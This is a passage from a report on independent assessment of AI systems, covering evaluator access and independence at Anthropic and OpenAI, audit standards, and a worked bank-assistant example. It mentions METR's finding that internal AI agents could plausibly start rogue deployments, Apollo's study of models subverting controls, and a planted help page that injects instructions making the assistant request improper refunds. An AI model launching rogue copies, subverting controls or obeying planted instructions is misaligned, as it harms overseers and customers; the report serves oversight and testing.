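METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) illustrates what testers can learn with greater access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR see more non-public information than in earlier evaluations and gave it more editorial independence. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (copies that run outside the company's control), but not to make them hard to shut down. Testers with only a chat window could not have reached that conclusion, because it depends on how well each company monitors its own systems.

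#### Security and secrecy

Developers have two serious objections to giving external testers access. One is that every outsider who holds sensitive information is another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its infrastructure and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally left exposed. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it counted both as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

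Assessors can reduce the security risk. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Casper and colleagues suggest combining technical, physical and legal safeguards, which can include having auditors work at the developer's offices. On-site work seems the best answer. The security objection to sending a model's weights to another organisation is strong, but it is much weaker when an assessor uses a company computer in a company office, because a new employee poses much the same risk.

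The secrecy objection is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors should receive only the information they need, and that training data and weights should be protected. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* showed the limits of that approach. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

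That is a legitimate reason, especially for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But readers can't weigh the redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The five questions about independence therefore matter more when a company redacts more.

#### Outsiders nobody invited

Some testers have no agreement with the developer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on researchers and users who find a flaw but have no safe way to report it. The paper recommends standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith research, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected, since a flaw in one company's model may also exist in another's.

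Uninvited testers decide what to test, which makes them very independent, but they have the least access of anyone. Developers worry, with some reason, that these testers will publish a working attack before anyone can repair the fault. Software companies have long dealt with this by agreeing on a waiting period before publication. The bank could do the same by giving outsiders an address for reports, a promise not to sue people who follow its rules, and a date after which they may publish.

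### The arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, several AI companies made public promises about outside assessment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described there, the pledge does not specify who would choose the auditors, what they would see or what they could publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee level" access too.

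Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Transluce at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in detail. For METR, the table also draws on METR's description of its funding, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

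| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessors? | Anthropic chose METR, which has six people there | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Who pays? | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses their models free of charge; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
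| Who grants access? | Anthropic, which describes the access as employee-like | OpenAI, for six weeks; it decides on any further requests |
| What is the scope? | METR's risk assessments, such as the one on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | OpenAI's own tests of whether its models deceive, manipulate or cheat |
| Who controls publication? | METR; Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions | Transluce; OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

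Neither company pays its assessors a fee, and both companies' assessors can tell readers if redactions mattered to their conclusions. These terms are clearly better than those in the 2025 contracts. But both companies still choose their assessors and decide what those assessors see.

Internal and external testers differ most in their access. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. The pilots could fulfil the accord and still fall short of the pledge, because the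 accord asks for less.

The rule about internal-only models is the most serious of Transluce's restrictions. If Apollo is right that some of the gravest risks arise before release, the results Transluce can't publish may be the ones readers most need. Two other terms partly offset this. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Publishing these details prevents a kind of selective reporting that registration alone would miss, in which a company shows assessors only what looks good.

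OpenAI's other three assessors work on different terms:

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to investigate, among them whether training rewards models for subverting their controls and whether subversion occurs during internal use. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
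- METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It would set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models as they train. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Transluce's work is mostly confirmation, Apollo's and METR's is mostly robustness testing, and Goodfire's is supplementation. The four embedded assessors therefore don't provide four independent checks on the same claim.

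*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports another of OpenAI's principles, that the company should have time to repair faults before assessors publish them. This is sensible when the fault is a working attack. Assessors then have to specify in their report which version had the fault, and the delay needs an end date so that OpenAI can't block publication indefinitely.

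#### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay, published in September before the team moved in, also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

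Friendship is a fair addition to the five questions, which don't cover it. The point about authority is also correct, since a bank examiner who is turned away can come back with legal powers and METR can't. But METR's record is some evidence against capture. It has told readers that Anthropic's published wording was less informative than it could have been and that the company removed most of the best evidence. A captured assessor would be less likely to do either. Still, the record is short, and the hard test will come when METR wants to publish something that could stop a launch.

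METR said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The disagreement with Gyges is therefore partly about how AI companies describe METR. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements fairly well, apart from its free use of models. It is more doubtful that people who rely on Anthropic's access, computers and office space are operationally independent.

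#### A government tester

A public body avoids some of these problems because taxpayers fund it. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that was evidently formerly called CAISI. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office and that this raised concerns about the centre's independence.

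An informal reporting line raises a concern about the last two of the five questions, though it doesn't show that anyone has altered a result. If the White House could influence what CAISSI tests or publishes, a clean result on a model the administration favours would be weaker evidence, and so would a damning result on a model from a company it dislikes. Readers should therefore ask whom a tester is independent of. CAISSI doesn't need AI companies' money and METR doesn't answer to the president, so agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

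### Accreditation and independent funding

In all the private arrangements, the company being assessed chooses its assessor. Alternatively, an outside body could accredit assessors, charge every developer a fee, and use the money to pay assessors that the developers did not choose. An assessor could then report a serious fault without risking the loss of a client. Accreditation would also help buyers such as the bank, which cannot easily tell a capable red team from one that only markets itself well.

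The industry accepts part of this. The Frontier Model Forum lists accreditation and sustainable funding among the field's remaining needs, though it does not propose taking the choice of assessor away from developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also borrows from auditing in other high-risk industries. It adds that good access will achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if developers largely disregard their findings when making decisions. Changing who pays would not stop developers from disregarding the findings.

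There are good arguments for waiting to accredit assessors. Few organisations can do this work, and the Forum says people who combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity are rare. Even with accreditation, the pool of assessors might be so small that developers know every member. The methods are also unsettled. An accrediting body that had approved test procedures in 2023 might have required fixed lists of attacks, which Nasr and colleagues later showed to be a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker can do. Strict entry rules could also shut out newcomers and the uninvited researchers whom Longpre and colleagues want to protect. METR has supported trying out evaluation arrangements first, without the "additional friction" of formal oversight. And if the government ran the scheme, it could come under the same political pressure that people now worry about at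 CAISSI.

Most of these objections apply to accrediting methods. They are weaker against rules of conduct, because those rules don't depend on which attacks work this year. Such rules include disclosing conflicts of interest, keeping information secure, and publishing who paid and what the developer refused to show. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a start. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

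The bank doesn't have to wait for a national scheme. Its audit committee, rather than the managers who want to launch the assistant, can choose and pay the outside firm. The firm can write its own attacks after seeing the list of claims, and register its plan with the committee before it starts testing. The contract can let the bank withhold the text of a working attack until the repair is finished, for at most 90 days. But it can also give the firm the right to tell the board and the bank's regulator everything it found and everything it asked to see but was refused.

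## How an assessor judges the evidence

The bank now has a file of test plans, attempt records, scan results and suppliers' answers. Its audit committee asks an assessor, who took no part in building or testing the assistant, which claims this evidence supports and how far. Management then decides whether to launch.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST's guide to this kind of work, SP 800-53A, predates the red-teaming of chatbots. It covers how to assess the security and privacy controls catalogued in SP 800-53. NIST (2022) released Revision 5 of the guide in January of that year. An assessor can examine documents and records, interview people, or test a control by operating it under set conditions and comparing its actual behavior with its expected behavior.

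According to NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), which introduced the draft revision, an assessment aims to find out how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The bank's refund permission check could fail on each of these points separately. It may be missing from the live release, it may be there but approve refunds to the wrong account, or it may work correctly while money leaves through some other route.

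Examining records takes the least effort of any method. In the red-team file, the assessor compares the plan with the results and counts the failures in the table of attempts again. In the supply chain file, the assessor compares the component list with purchasing records and network logs, which may reveal an unlisted service. However, the assessor may not detect a false record this way, because it can look exactly like a true one.

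Interviews help the assessor judge the evidence. The assessor can usefully ask a red-teamer which attack came closest to working, because someone who spent two weeks attacking the assistant will answer immediately and in detail. The assessor should also ask different people the same question. A developer might say that the bank tolerates a vulnerable image package because the assistant never handles images, while a branch employee mentions customers who send photographs of receipts.

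Testing takes the most time and gives the most conclusive evidence. The assessor can rerun an attack that the bank says it has fixed. To test the supply chain, the assessor can change a single weight in a copy of the search model and try to install the altered copy. If the installation succeeds, the bank's signature check isn't working, even if the file contains many valid signatures.

The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*, a summary of the guide's section on methods, adds that assessors should choose the method that suits the objective rather than the most convenient one. The convenient choice is tempting because documents are always available and testers are often busy. Assessors also have to set each check's depth (how closely to look) and coverage (how many things to look at). For example, rerunning a hundred attacks once each gives more coverage but less depth than rerunning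 one attack a hundred times.

### The controls that call for such tests

NIST is also adapting the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI through overlays, which are selections of controls with advice for a particular use. The work is behind schedule. NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline in January and planned to release public drafts of the first two volumes by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft when NIST renamed the project on October 20. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

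The outline covers predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. Generative AI and agents, which matter more to the bank, will get their own volumes. The proposed controls are still a useful index for an assessor:

| Control | Subject | Closest evidence in the bank's file |
|---|---|---|
| CA-08 and SA-11(05) | Penetration testing, by the organisation and by the developer | Red-team tests |
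| SA-11(02) | The developer's threat modelling and vulnerability analysis | Threat model |
| RA-05 | Vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Nightly dependency scan |
| SI-07 | Integrity of software and information | File hashes |
| SR-04 | Provenance | Component list |
| SR-11 | Authenticity of components | Publisher's signature |

In these codes, "SI" stands for "system and information integrity". The outline omits the full catalogue's entry for red-team exercises, CA-08(02), though NIST says the outline's list is incomplete. The outline also assumes that the organisation already has ordinary security controls for a moderate-impact system. An assessor should check that assumption, because a red-team test of the assistant means little if anyone at the bank can edit the permission check.

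### What a credible file contains

The file on a working system normally records some problems. Testers found failures, developers repaired them, and the testers attacked the repaired release with both old and new attacks. Some failures remain, and the file gives their rate with an interval. It also lists each alarm from the dependency scanner, with the decision taken and the name of the person responsible, and notes the known gaps in the component list.

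A file with no failures at all is a reason to ask about the test. Suppose that 80% of competent red-team tests of new AI products find at least one failure of some kind, and that 10% of weak ones do. (These figures are illustrative.) If the assessor starts out thinking that a test is as likely to be competent as weak, a spotless file should lower the probability of competence from 50% to 18%. The assessor should then ask:

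- Which known fault did the same procedure find?
- Were the tools connected, and which safeguards were on?
- How many different ideas did the testers try, apart from variants?
- Did they discard any attempts, and why?
- Who decided what counted as a failure, and when?

Good answers can settle an assessor's doubts about the file. The bank's refund test found nothing in 300 attempts, but the testers had found seven of ten planted defects with the same procedure, and the advice test run alongside it did find failures. An assessor has much less reason to suspect a clean result for one narrow claim than clean results for everything.

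The same reasoning applies to the supply chain. If the agent library's scanner has raised no alarm in a year, the assessor should check that it scans the library's dependencies as well as the library itself, and that its database is up to date. If the provenance column is completely filled in, someone may simply have copied the suppliers' own descriptions.

A team that knows assessors expect failures could leave three harmless ones in the file, such as a rude reply and two wrong branch opening times, and make a show of fixing them. The assessor should therefore look for failures that bear on the claims, because even a long list of spelling mistakes doesn't show that anyone tried hard to steal a refund.

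### A scale of conclusions

NIST has no official scale for reporting what such a file proves, so this report uses its own, given below. The scale applies to one claim at a time, because the same file can be excellent evidence for a claim about refunds and useless for one about advice.

| Conclusion | Red-team evidence it needs | Supply chain evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control shown to work within stated limits | A plan written before the test; the release in use; a procedure that has found known faults; complete counts; repairs that survived old and new attacks; remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance; a sample that the assessor reproduced | Live files that match the tested ones; a signature from the expected publisher; a decision on every known flaw; tests suited to the component; provenance gaps that another control covers |
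| Partly shown | Sound tests of part of the claim, or of all of it with one important weakness, such as no positive control | Good evidence for some components but not others, or proof that a file is genuine with little testing of how it behaves |
| Not shown | No version, no counts or no working tool; or a confirmed failure without a repair that held | Suppliers' statements alone; live files that nobody can match to tested ones; known flaws without decisions |

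An assessor who marks a claim "not shown" should say whether nobody tested it or a test contradicted it. The bank needs to run a test in the first case and make a repair in the second.

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports one commenter's view that audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be legally liable for false assurance. These questions work well for individual checks, such as whether a hash matches. But somebody still has to decide whether finding seven out of ten planted defects is good enough, and a yes-or-no format would hide that judgement. NTIA thinks that an audit without fixed standards may become an analysis of several factors, in which case disclosing its scope and method is critical.

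An organisation could exploit the scale by making narrow claims, which are easier to show. The bank, for example, could reach the top row by claiming only that "no one can obtain a refund through an English help page". A claim's limits should therefore appear wherever the conclusion does. The assessor should also compare the claims with what the assistant can do, to see which claims are missing.

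### The bank examiners' framework

The OCC published its framework for examiners on November 4, 2026. The framework has sixteen components grouped under six "pillars". One pillar, Assurance, is about evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". It covers testing, documentation, vendor risk, and internal audit with independent challenge. Independent challenge means review by people who are able and free to object.

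The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation. The technology's sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. The bank assistant can move money and change addresses, so an examiner might take it more seriously than you would expect from its $100 limit.

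Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives more detail on each subject:

- **Testing:** its range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on how material the use is.
- **Vendors:** a bank may adapt its validation to how much it relies on outside models or models that change continuously.
- **Documentation:** before launch and after a material change, a bank may record what the system is for, what it must not do, which data it can reach and which actions it can take.
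- **Monitoring:** a bank may watch for rare events that could do serious harm, as well as average performance.

"May" and "could" appear throughout because the OCC is not setting requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. A bank that writes "compliant with the OCC framework" in its file has misunderstood the framework. The OCC also doesn't require a separate risk appetite for AI, so the bank can judge improper refunds by the limits it already has for fraud and payment errors.

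The framework is still a useful guide to the questions a bank will face. Examiners were already asking some of them before November. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations. Assessors should also watch for files that cite the agencies' 2011 guidance on model risk, which the OCC and two other regulators have rescinded (OCC, 2026). The principles that replaced it apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the November framework is more relevant to the assistant.

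### Audit guidelines for model providers

The bank can't inspect its model supplier's records, but an auditor working for the supplier could. The industry group behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) published them in June for auditors of companies that develop, train and distribute AI models. Among other things, auditors should verify that the provider:

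- red-teams its models regularly, including in several languages and with input other than text, and uses the findings to improve its controls;
- retests repaired models, under attack where that is relevant;
- monitors open-source libraries for known flaws;
- signs its model files and validates them before deployment;
- documents what changed since the previous version.

The best advice is for the auditor to get a complete inventory of models before choosing which to inspect, and to check it against training logs and deployment systems. Otherwise, even a random sample can miss the worst cases because they were never on the list. The bank's assessor can check the findings log in the same way, by searching the 600 conversations for confirmed failures that were never logged.

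The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to sample repair records too, including tickets and patch logs, and to judge whether the repairs were timely. But its entries on red-teaming set no minimum number of attempts or acceptable failure rate, and it leaves much to the auditor's judgement. A provider could red-team every month with the same outdated attacks and still have plenty of documents to show for it. The bank should therefore treat a favourable audit under these guidelines as evidence that the supplier has a process, not as a pass mark, and ask for the numbers that the process produced.

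### When evidence expires

A test result remains true of the system that the testers attacked, but that may no longer be the system in use. Some changes affect only part of the file:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | The advice results, and anything else that depends on how the model responds | Code tests of the permission check; the search model's signature |
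| New tool or permission | The threat model, and claims about what the assistant cannot do | Tests of the old tools, unless the new one opens another route to them |
| Changed supplier or subcontractor | The old supplier's answers, contract terms and audit reports | Evidence about components from others |
| New class of attack | The assumption that the tested attacks resemble real ones | The counts themselves, for the attacks in the test |

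A change in permissions can matter even if the failure rate stays the same. If the bank raised the refund limit from $100 to $500, the 1% upper bound on successful attacks might still hold. But 20 improper refunds a month would cost $10,000 instead of $2,000, and the higher limit would probably attract more determined attackers.

New attacks are the easiest trigger to miss because nothing at the bank has changed. An assessor can learn which attacks to ask about by comparing the edition of NIST's attack taxonomy named in the refund test record with the newest edition.

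Fixed dates are a useful fallback but a poor substitute for these triggers. The Cloud Security Alliance wants independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. If a supplier replaces its model every three months, an annual audit alone will mostly describe models that nobody uses any more. The only warning that the bank's rented model has changed may be a shift in the answers to the 50 daily questions.

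A failed test stays relevant for longer than a passed one. If an attack worked on the last release, it is sensible to assume that it works on the next one until someone shows otherwise.

### The bank assistant's file

The bank wants to launch release 3.2, which differs from 3.1 only in its rewritten advice rules. The testers made 300 fresh attempts to get investment advice from it, and the compliance officer confirmed no failures. The bank then closed the three findings from the first advice test. Its log now contains 40 closed findings, most of them from earlier releases. (These details, and those below, are illustrative.)

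The assessor draws 10 of the 40 at random and reruns each attack ten times. Two still work.

One is the conversation about the bond fund. In three of the ten reruns, the assistant again tells the assessor that the fund would suit someone in that position. The testers had repeated this attack only three times after the repair. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three times in a row, so they closed the finding on very weak evidence.

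The other is a planted help page that makes the language model request a refund that isn't owed. The bank had closed this finding after adding a sentence to the system prompt. The model still makes the request in eight of the ten reruns, and the permission check rejects it every time. The bank should have expected this, because 27 of the 30 scenarios in its own positive control produced an improper refund with the check off, but apparently nobody compared that result with the log.

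Two of the ten findings sampled still work. The sample is small, but it puts the number of closed findings that still work at between 2 and 20 of the 40, with 95% confidence. The number could be higher, because an attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing in all ten reruns. The bank can no longer treat "closed" as evidence of a repair, and it should rerun the other 30.

#### Refunds

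The two reruns don't undermine the refund test, which relied on the ledger and a sealed log. The assessor checks 30 of the test's records against the ledger, and all of them match. Release 3.2 has the same permission check, agent library and rented model, as far as anyone can tell, so the result has not expired under the bank's retest rule.

The assessor can also test the permission check directly. A refund request may name the right or wrong account, be within or above the limit, be owed or not, and have been paid already or not. The assessor can try all 16 combinations, and the check approves only the one it should. The assessor then reads the code to confirm that nothing else affects the decision, such as a message in which the model claims to have a manager's approval.

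The conclusion for refunds is **control shown to work within stated limits**. The limits are that the bank's records of what it owes are correct, that the software around the check is genuine, and that there is no other route to the money. The original wording, that hidden instructions "cannot" trigger an unauthorised refund, is still too strong. The second rerun also shows that the check provides nearly all the protection, since the model will submit almost any request.

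#### Investment advice

The claim that customers cannot obtain prohibited advice is **not shown**, because an old attack still works. The 300 attempts on release 3.2 that produced no prohibited advice add little support, because they used new attacks.

#### Components

The bank claims that the live system contains only approved components, with no known flaws left unaddressed. This is **partly shown**. The hashes of the search model and the agent library match those of the tested files, and the installation process rejects the assessor's altered copy of the search model. But the bank can't establish which version of the rented model it is using or what data that model was trained on.

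The vulnerable image package is also still there, although the bank had accepted it only until this release. Updating the package changes the agent library, so under its own rule the bank must repeat the refund test. The assessor should say so, because otherwise the bank has a reason to leave the package alone.

#### The missing claim

The assistant can change customers' addresses, but the bank's two red-team tests covered only refunds and advice. The claim that the assistant changes an address only for the account's owner is therefore also **not shown**. The gap matters because a criminal who redirects someone's post may be able to do much more damage than one who obtains $100.

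#### What management has to decide

| Claim | Conclusion | Decision for management |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Shown within stated limits | Whether to rely on a single control |
| Investment advice | Not shown; contradicted | Whether to delay, or launch without this subject |
| Components | Partly shown | Whether to accept a model whose version and training data the bank doesn't know |
| Address changes | Not shown; untested | Whether to disconnect the tool until testers have attacked it |

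For refunds, management should look at the pessimistic figure as well as the best case. At the 3.4% upper bound, which allows for strong correlation within scenarios, 2,000 attacks a month could cost up to $6,800. If the bank would tolerate only five improper refunds a month, it is really relying on the direct test of the permission check. A daily cap on the assistant's total payouts would be a cheap second control that limits the loss even if the check fails.

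Management can accept some refund fraud as a cost of business, but it has less freedom over investment advice because, as Morrison Foerster notes in its summary of the OCC framework, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. Passing investment questions to a person is more sensible. That handover is a new control, so the testers have to attack it too, above all with conversations that move gradually from general facts to a recommendation.

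An assessor has to judge whether to accept a rented model with incomplete provenance, because a bank that insisted on full provenance might find no supplier. Accepting the gap is reasonable for refunds, where the permission check works whatever the model does, but not for anything that depends on the model behaving well.

The person who makes these decisions must have the authority to stop the launch and must not have built the assistant. NTIA suggests that audits look for such a person. The record should include their name, the figure they accepted, and the changes that would reopen the decision. If they launch against the assessor's advice, the assessor's conclusion should stay in the file next to theirs.
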